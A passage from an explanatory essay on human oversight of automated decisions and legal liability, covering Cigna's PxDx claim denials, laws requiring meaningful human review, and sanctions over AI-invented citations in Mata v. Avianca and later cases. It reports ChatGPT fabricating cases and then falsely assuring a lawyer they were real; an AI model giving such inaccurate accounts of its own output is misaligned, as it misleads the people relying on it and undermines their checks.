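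For someone overseeing an AI system, B includes the time and effort of checking its output. Htin argues that this effort can be impossibly large. A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool because it finds patterns in scans that no doctor can see. A doctor can't verify such a finding by looking at the scan, so B is effectively infinite and the doctor is not negligent for not verifying it. That is fair to the doctor, but it could leave an injured patient with nobody to claim against.

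Htin's answer is to give duties to the organisations that control the conditions of oversight:

- **Deployers**, the organisations that use an AI system, would be negligent if they put a person in charge of it without designing the job around what people can do. They would have to show overseers when the system is uncertain and train them on its failures. Sometimes they would have to slow the process down, for example by having a judge write down their reasoning before seeing a risk score.
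- **Developers** would face a presumption of negligence when their system caused a harm that nobody could explain. They could rebut it by showing that they had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
- **Both** would have to keep monitoring the system after release and report serious failures to a central database.

Courts would also distinguish real oversight from "warm body" roles, in which a person is present but has no influence. Some legislation already moves in this direction. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that an AI system caused a harm if the technology makes causation too difficult for the victim to prove.

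Htin's proposed duty on deployers would have given Herzberg's family a strong claim against Uber over the Tempe crash, but Uber settled with them anyway. The proposal concerns civil claims for damages, so it would not have prevented the criminal charge against Vasquez or required prosecutors to charge the company. Addressing that uneven outcome would also require changing the criminal law.

Another objection to protecting developers who follow a standard is that a company can produce the paperwork without making oversight work. Htin cites a Texas law that already offers such a safe harbour. Before the crash, Uber could have pointed to a three-week training course, a written ban on phones, a camera in every car and a tablet designed to make the operator's job easier. But it lacked evidence that its operators were watching the road. A standard that required measured results, such as how often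 operators look away, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' experiment weakens the objection that overseers who face less liability might check less, because making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But the pilots were accountable to researchers and did not face the threat of a lawsuit or a criminal record, so the experiment doesn't rule the effect out. The safest course is probably to reduce an overseer's liability only where working conditions made checking impracticable, and to keep it where the overseer had time to check and didn't.

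Some scholars prefer strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Htin rejects this, arguing that it would discourage innovation and make developers answer for every misuse of their systems. That overstates the risk, since a claimant would normally still have to show a defect. Strict liability would also mean that courts didn't have to decide what an ideally attentive overseer would have done. For document review, however, it reaches the wrong company, because a developer has no say in how many drafts an employer gives each reviewer.

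All these rules apply after someone has been hurt, when the missed warning looks obvious. The NTSB recommended that Arizona also check companies before they test automated cars. Each company would have to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and experts would assess it before the state granted a permit. Arizona had not developed such a process by the time of the report, more than a year and a half after the crash.

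A state could examine a handful of car-testing programmes in this way, but it could hardly examine every office where someone approves AI drafts. Employers would have to keep their own records of how many drafts each reviewer handles and how long each check takes. A reviewer accused of missing an error could use those records to show whether there had been time to find it.

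## Insurance denials and laws that demand meaningful human review

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, kept monthly records of how many claims each of its reviewing doctors handled and how fast, and reporters obtained some of them. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reports that over two months in 2022, Cigna doctors used an automated system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

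Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors therefore had a formal duty to check such claims, and a doctor signed each denial.

### How Cigna denied claims in batches

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is much simpler than a language model, but it similarly gives the reviewer a finished decision to approve.

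1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. Software compared the codes on each incoming claim with the list. Cigna says that it paid correctly coded claims automatically.
3. Claims that didn't match went to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
4. The medical director signed the denials electronically, in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

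Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds per claim, that is about 40 hours of work.

Former executives said processing an ordinary denial could cost up to a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A full review of each claim could easily have cost more than that, so the savings depended on doctors doing very little review.

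One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary, although the test had shown that he was deficient. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

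### Cigna's defence and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In a later statement, quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna added that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, because it is a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list, though it probably isn't AI as most people use the term.

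Cigna's better argument is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side summarises its case. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. That review might be enough for a claim with an obviously wrong code, but it would not have been enough for van Terheyden's claim, which depended on his medical record.

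Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the PxDx algorithm. Judge Drozd rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (United States District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He held that the plans could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even be said to oversee the algorithm.

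At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors spent. The judge also ruled for Cigna on several points. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He barred three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, from challenging PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed it had not used PxDx on their claims.

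In the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August, both sides agreed to dismiss a fourth plaintiff, which leaves two. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to apply to represent everyone in the same position. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. Whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed the claims is still undecided.

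### What review times and overturned decisions can show

A very short review time, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical file, can prove that the reviewer did not read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did, since a reviewer can leave a file open while answering email.

An average can also hide large differences between claims. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the rest would average 1.2 seconds. An auditor would therefore want to know how long the doctor spent on each claim and what was on the screen. If the former employees are right that Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, an extra five minutes per claim would have achieved little.

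The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that the reviewer rejects, is just as ambiguous. If the system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of its recommendations, the same rate as a reviewer who rejects every hundredth one without looking. ProPublica could not establish how many of the claims that Cigna ran through PxDx were approved.

Few people appeal, which limits appeals as an independent check on denials. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials. In 2021, customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials, according to federal data cited by PBS News Hour. If patients appealed 5% of 300,000 denials and won 80% of those appeals, 12,000 denials, or 4% of the total, would be known to be wrong. Nobody would have looked again at the 285,000 denials that patients didn't appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere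 from 4% to 99%.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless. Cigna says its medical directors overturn denials when an appeal supplies new information. That is a fair defense of the individual doctor, but it also suggests that the first review was done without the information that mattered.

Cigna could estimate how many of its denials were wrong by taking a random sample of signed denials and having independent doctors decide them again with the full medical records. This would cost a few hundred dollars per claim, but a few hundred claims would be enough for a useful estimate. To test whether its reviewers were checking, Cigna could also slip some plainly unjustified denials into their batches.

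### Green's case against human oversight policies

Laws that require human review usually rest on the assumption that people can do it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined the human role in 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

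Green argues that none of these approaches has much evidence behind it. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding a person who signs off on them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and in most of the studies he reviews they don't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges overrule risk-assessment tools, they often do so to detain people the tools would release, and they are harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score.

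The documents that call for meaningful review don't define it precisely, but they imply that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green finds that these conditions are hard to meet or don't help. In some experiments, for example, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust the algorithm more when it was wrong.

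Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm by making a bad system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it accurate.

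Oversight also moves blame to the person at the end of the process, an effect Elish calls the "moral crumple zone." When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green is also sceptical of override rates as a test of human review. European guidance treats it as a sign that a decision is really automated if the reviewer nearly always agrees with the system. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

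He proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the published justification.

The first stage seems reasonable, because an agency that relies on human reviewers ought to know how many errors they catch. The second is more doubtful, because public approval doesn't make an algorithm accurate, and a slow process could keep worse human decisions in place. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. His plan covers only government, so extending it to private insurers would require a state regulator to approve their algorithms.

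Another reply is that better training and design could make oversight work. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, for example if people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that it can be enough, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than people and then ask people to correct them, and he argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

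That is convincing for predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the reviewer cannot look up the answer, but much less so for a citation, which a lawyer can check in minutes. It also doesn't fit PxDx, where a doctor with the patient's file would have known more than the software. Green's evidence shows that human review is unreliable, but review that catches half the errors may still be worth having, provided nobody treats it as proof that the system is safe.

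### A formal model of the human's part

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, share many of Green's worries but concentrate on where the human enters the process. They model the human as the "oracle" in an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer.

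A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different possible outputs. The option of stopping the machine doesn't count. This gives three kinds of set-up:

- **Trivial monitoring.** The machine asks no real queries. The human can let it finish or stop it, but can't change the result.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine does its work, asks one real query and outputs the answer. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
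- **Involved interaction.** The machine asks several real queries and continues computing between them, which is a form of Turing reduction.

A route planner for drivers could offer one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask about preferences throughout the planning. A single choice from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, routes could in principle replace twenty yes-or-no questions, but no driver could use a list that long.

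Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because with each question the human learns something about what the machine is doing and gets another chance to influence it. But this also makes it harder to say whose decision caused a failure. Long exchanges can tire people, and a series of small questions may make them feel in control without affecting the result much.

PxDx was an endpoint action if a Cigna medical director could reject a proposed denial and have the claim paid, and trivial monitoring if the director could only sign or decline to sign. The classification depends on what the reviewer is able to do, so it is the same whether the review takes one second or ten minutes. A regulator could use it to rule out set-ups in which review is pointless, but would still need evidence about how reviewers behave in the others.

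### What four laws count as real review

| Law | Test | Who must meet it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Human involvement must be more than a token gesture | Organisations that use personal data to make significant decisions about people | Has applied since May 2018 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | There must be "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | The same kinds of organisation in the UK | In force since February 2026 |
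| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively | Mainly providers, who design the system; deployers must assign competent overseers | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Senate Bill 1120 (California) | A licensed clinician must decide, after considering the individual patient | Health plans and insurers that California regulates | In force since January 2025 |

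The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. An organisation can avoid this rule by putting a person in the process, which gives it a reason to add someone who does nothing.

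Regulators have tried to address this gap through guidance. Green reports that the EU's data protection authorities require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the UK's Information Commissioner says a rubber-stamped decision still falls under Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant information. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds without the patients' records would not meet this standard.

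The EU's Court of Justice has also looked beyond who formally makes a decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The lender's staff formally made the final decision, but Chiodo and colleagues describe their role as an endpoint action that had reverted to trivial monitoring.

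The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 in British law and moved the idea of meaningful involvement from the guidance into the statute. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify. It is also more permissive than the GDPR, since organisations may now make most significant decisions without human involvement if they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. The strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records.

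Article 14 of the **AI Act** requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It also requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of what it calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. Skitka's experiment gives this requirement modest support, since explaining the bias to students reduced only one of its two kinds of error.

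For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 forbids anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are important because Skitka's pairs shared a screen and did no better than individuals. But EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate, and those are the fields where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

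None of this is binding yet. The duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes merely bought time.

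**California's Senate Bill 1120** is the narrowest and most specific of the four laws. The state already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that rule. The new law bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. An insurer would gain little by arguing that its system isn't AI, because the wording also covers other software.

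The law also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. It sets no minimum review time, and federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. But an investigator can check whether a clinician opened a patient's history before signing a denial, which is much easier than judging whether the clinician's involvement was "meaningful".

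## Mata v. Avianca and the sanctions that followed

A judge who finds a nonexistent court decision cited in a brief knows that the check failed, because nobody can have read the decision. The judge still has to work out who should have checked, why they didn't and how much each is to blame. By contrast, Cigna and its patients are still arguing about whether doctors reviewed the claims.

In the best-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. On 1 March his lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had suspended the deadline, but six of the court decisions they cited did not exist.

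### One lawyer wrote it and another signed

According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, researched and wrote the brief. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He read the brief for style and grammar but looked up none of the cases and didn't ask Schwartz how he had found them, although he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court.

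Schwartz's firm subscribed to Fastcase, a legal database, but its account gave only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for "case law in support", "specific holdings" and "more cases", and ChatGPT invented some each time. These later requests were worded as if such cases existed. A search of a legal database could have returned nothing, which would have been a sign that his argument might lack support.

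ChatGPT gave Schwartz only summaries and excerpts of cases. He found two of the cases on Fastcase but couldn't find the full text of another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The judge could not tell whether he looked for it before filing the brief or only before a later submission, but either way Schwartz did not disclose the result. His search was the right check and had exposed the problem, but he explained the result away because, as he told the judge, "I just never thought it could be made up."

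### Asking ChatGPT whether its cases were real

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. This answer verified nothing because it came from the program that had invented the cases. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have checked the citations.

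The evidence doesn't establish that Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and was reassured, before filing. His first affidavit, in May, suggested that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. No date was given for the exchange. Judge Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

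### Ten weeks of warnings

On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court in a filing that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the filing to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get hold of.

The judge also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation when Schwartz was the one away.

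On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, with text from eight of the nine decisions attached. He swore that he had been unable to locate the ninth, which he said the court in *Varghese* had cited. The opening of the attached *Varghese* text should have made any reader suspicious. The text starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

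On 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's warning, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

### What Rule 11 already required

Castel needed no special rule about AI, and he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Under Rule 11, the signer must make a reasonable inquiry and be satisfied that the filing's legal arguments rest on existing law, which doesn't include invented decisions, or on a serious argument for changing it. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending an argument after learning it is baseless breaks the rule again.

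Rule 11 made it harder for Castel to punish the lawyers because he was acting on his own initiative. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, and after that the judge can punish conduct that was merely unreasonable. A lawyer gets no such grace period when the judge starts the process, so the federal appeals court for New York requires the judge to find "subjective bad faith". Conscious avoidance can satisfy this test. It means that the lawyer was aware that something was very probably true and deliberately did not confirm it.

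Castel assessed each lawyer separately. Schwartz had hidden his failure to find *Varghese*. He had also said that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, when it was his only source for the substance of the argument. LoDuca had lied about his vacation and had sworn to an affidavit without knowing whether it was true. Castel also found that LoDuca had signed the original brief in bad faith, because LoDuca had made no inquiry at all. He wrote that a poor inquiry might only have been unreasonable. This distinction is awkward because it makes a signer who looks up two or three cases and misses the fakes harder to punish than one who looks up none.

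The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. The lawyers defending them also had to correct their own brief, because the first version listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities.

### Brushing off the question

The High Court dealt with two English cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the first, a junior barrister named Forey had supplied five invented cases for a claim against a London council.

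The council's lawyers noticed and asked about them. Ayinde's side apologised but did not consider itself "obliged to explain anything further", according to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025). It also said it hoped the council was not raising "technicalities" to avoid serious research. Forey denied that AI was responsible, though she accepted that AI-generated summaries of her web searches might have been the source. If they were, she had relied on a language model without choosing to, and a rule that applies only to lawyers who knowingly use AI would not have covered her.

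The court decided that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start any, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. It had also referred her to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers.

Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* recounts that in the second case the client, Hamad Al-Haroun, did legal research using publicly available AI tools, among other resources, and his solicitor, Hussain, relied on the results without checking them. Hussain filed a witness statement that cited 18 invented cases. The court called it extraordinary that a lawyer had depended on his client for the accuracy of legal research. It found that his conduct fell short of contempt but referred him to his regulator.

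American lawyers have also tried to play down invented cases. In *LNU v. Blanche*, two immigration lawyers filed briefs containing nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations, which they later defended as typos. The law firm Steptoe reports that the federal appeals court for the western states suspended both lawyers in June 2026. The excuse was weak because a typo in a citation usually leads to the wrong page of a real case.

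Courts are right to treat an evasive answer more harshly than a prompt confession, because evasion wastes the time of everyone who then has to look for the cited cases. But leniency for confessing only matters after someone has noticed the problem.

### When both sides invent cases

In *Mata* and *Ayinde*, the opponents found the fake citations, as they should in an adversarial system, where each side has a motive to test the other's brief. But neither side found the fake citations in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over a lawyer's fees.

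Judge Aycock found the invented cases herself while preparing to rule on two motions. In its December *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi told the lawyers to bring two copies of six cited decisions to a hearing. The city's lawyers had cited four of them and Withers's lawyers the other two. Withers's lawyers had also responded to a city brief without noticing that it cited an invented case.

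The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order*, from June 2026, describes what each of the four lawyers had done.

| Lawyer | Role | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Drafted for Withers | Used an AI drafting program and did not verify its cases | $2,500 fine, two-year ban from the court |
| Ridgeway | Local counsel for Withers | Discussed the drafts but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
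| Williams | Drafted for the city | Used an AI research tool and did not verify its cases | $3,500 fine, two-year ban from the court |
| McClinton | Local counsel for the city | Had let Williams add his signature to papers he hadn't read | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

Williams's firm already had a written policy requiring its lawyers to verify the tool's output, and most of the legal training courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. In her first account, she said the tool was not built to cover Mississippi law. A specialist legal tool would still have needed checking. UNC Law Library cites 2025 research by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering.

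Williams also pointed out that her legal propositions were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, calling it, in another judge's words, "a stroke of pure luck". That seems right, because lighter sanctions for lucky guesses would reward lawyers for skipping the check whenever they felt sure of the law, and the court would still have to find out whether they were right.

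Aycock found that the two drafters had acted in bad faith but that the local counsel had only been careless. She could still fine the local counsel under Rule 11, because the appeals court for her region judges a lawyer's inquiry by an objective standard. Castel had called it bad faith when LoDuca signed a brief without checking any of its law, so two judges described rather similar conduct in different terms. (The duties of local counsel and supervisors raise further questions, which bar associations have begun to address.)

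The clients suffered as well. Aycock could not decide the city's main motion on the tainted briefs, so she stayed the case and cancelled the trial set for March 2026. Both sides then had to find new lawyers.

After the judge's first order, Ridgeway checked every citation in every paper filed for Withers since the case reached that court. She found a fake quotation, several misstatements of law and one of the invented cases in a second filing. Rule 11 had already required this check, and one lawyer completed it in a matter of weeks.

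Wilson's later conduct is more discouraging. She apologised at the hearing on 20 January 2026. On 16 and 18 March, when she knew the risk and was still waiting to learn her punishment, she filed two papers in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. She again admitted that she had not verified what the AI wrote.

Fines of this size are probably a weak deterrent by themselves. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and each citation takes five minutes to check, checking a brief with 30 citations costs $750. A lawyer who thought only about money would skip the check unless the chance of a $3,000 fine were above 25%. Bans, disciplinary referrals and bad publicity do a lawyer much more harm, but they came too late to change what Wilson did in March.

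### Invented cases in judges' orders

A judge is the last person who can catch an invented case before it affects a ruling, but judges sometimes miss them. In a California case described by Techdirt, a technology news site, an invented citation started in a blog post on Reddit. One party repeated it in a sworn declaration, and that party's lawyer copied it into a letter. The opposing lawyer then put it into a draft order, which the judge signed. It later appeared in the appeal papers.

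Each person in that chain had some reason to think that somebody else had checked the citation. The opposing lawyer's use of it must have looked especially reassuring, since lawyers don't usually let the other side's authorities go unchallenged. By the end, both parties and a court appeared to support the citation, although apparently nobody had looked it up.

Something similar happened in a Georgia murder case. Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) reports that a 2025 order refusing the defendant a new trial contained numerous "fictitious or misattributed case citations". The state's supreme court traced them to a prosecutor's misuse of AI, barred her from appearing before it for six months, and ordered her to take further training. If nobody had noticed the errors, the defendant would have been denied a new trial partly because of law that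 didn't exist.

### Witnesses who never testified

Looking up every case would not have caught the invented testimony in a brief filed in New Mexico. Stephen Aarons used ChatGPT to prepare the main brief in his appeal against a client's murder conviction. Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that the brief described testimony by police officers and other witnesses who did not exist.

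Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) gives more detail from the court's order. Four of the witnesses in the defence lawyer's brief were fabricated, including two police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people, one of whom supposedly testified that the defendant had threatened him. In addition, it misrepresented two of the New Mexico Supreme Court's own decisions.

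A database of court decisions does not reveal errors like these. Aarons needed to compare each statement about the evidence with the trial record. This takes longer than looking up a case, and no general citation checker can do it without the transcript. Most discussion of AI errors has concentrated on citations, which could lead a lawyer to think that only citations need checking.

Aarons admitted that he had not verified the facts or the law before signing, and that he had not told his client. In September 2026 the court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It said he had shown "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". The fine was the same as in *Mata*, a knee injury case, although Aarons's client had been convicted of murder.

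### How many cases there are

The database kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, listed 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed (68%) were from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor.

Charlotin normally adds a case to the database only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. He does not try to count every fake citation.

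The total therefore counts decisions in which a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it. It leaves out fake citations that nobody spotted and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge said anything. It also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. One entry may cover a single bad citation or, as in *Withers*, several briefs by opposing sides.

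People without lawyers account for a large share of the cases. Rule 11 also applies to them in federal court, but they have no professional licence to lose and often no access to a paid legal database. Among lawyers, those who file such papers usually represent the plaintiff, according to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a university research centre. The analysis found only two cases involving government lawyers. Some of its details, such as whether a lawyer worked alone, are guesses.

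New cases have begun to fall. Charlotin counted 462, 435 and 376 in the first three quarters of 2026, a drop of 19% from the first quarter to the third. He thinks better models explain the decline. That explanation fits Liu and colleagues' tests, except for the rise with GPT-5.1.

Other explanations are possible. Some decisions probably reach the database late, which would make the latest quarter's count too low. Lawyers may be checking more carefully after three years of bad publicity, or judges may have stopped writing about a problem that is no longer new. Court decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. The *Withers* briefs dated from late 2025 and the sanctions from June 2026, so a fall in the summer of 2026 may reflect lawyers' tools and habits from the previous winter.

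The errors are also reportedly changing, from invented cases to real cases that the filing misdescribes. If so, part of the decline may mean that courts are catching a smaller share of the errors, because a misdescribed case is harder to spot than an invented one. The brief in *Mata* already contained both kinds. Castel noted that all but two of its real authorities failed to support the points for which Schwartz cited them, and one of those two supported its point only in part. The invented cases got the attention because Avianca's lawyers could not find them.

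## Court orders and rules on verifying AI-assisted filings

The New York Times reported on the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* on 27 May 2023. Three days later, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas, became the first judge to respond with a standing order on generative AI, according to the Judicature article *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023).

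The text of Judge Starr's order appears in *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Lawyers had to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked any AI-drafted text "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". (Print reporters are the bound volumes in which courts publish their decisions.) Starr said he would strike filings from any lawyer who did not file a certificate. His reasons were that AI programs make things up and, unlike lawyers, swear no oath. Anyone who thought a program was reliable enough for legal briefs could ask his permission to use it and explain why.

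The order is most useful in specifying where the check must take place. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, had asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, which would not have satisfied the order. The timing is a weakness in a later version, because filers give the certificate when they first appear in a case. They use a template, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, in which they promise that a person "will" check any AI-drafted language. A lawyer might sign that promise months before writing the brief in a hurry.

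The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate in November 2023. King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) quotes the proposal, which would have required a human to review and approve all AI-generated text. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) reports that many lawyers told the court the rule was unnecessary because they were already responsible for accuracy. A Texas Lawbook article also warned of "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes over the certificates.

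In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule on AI-assisted filings. In its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that existing rules already require them to check their filings carefully, and added that "I used AI" will not excuse an offence.

Individual judges remained free to write their own orders. By the end of 2025, at least 300 had adopted orders or local rules on AI, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). In Starr's district, a rule covering all judges now requires a brief to disclose on its first page any use of generative AI, as Yeary notes in a survey of such orders for the Drug and Device Law Blog.

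### What four current orders require

| Order | What the filer must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
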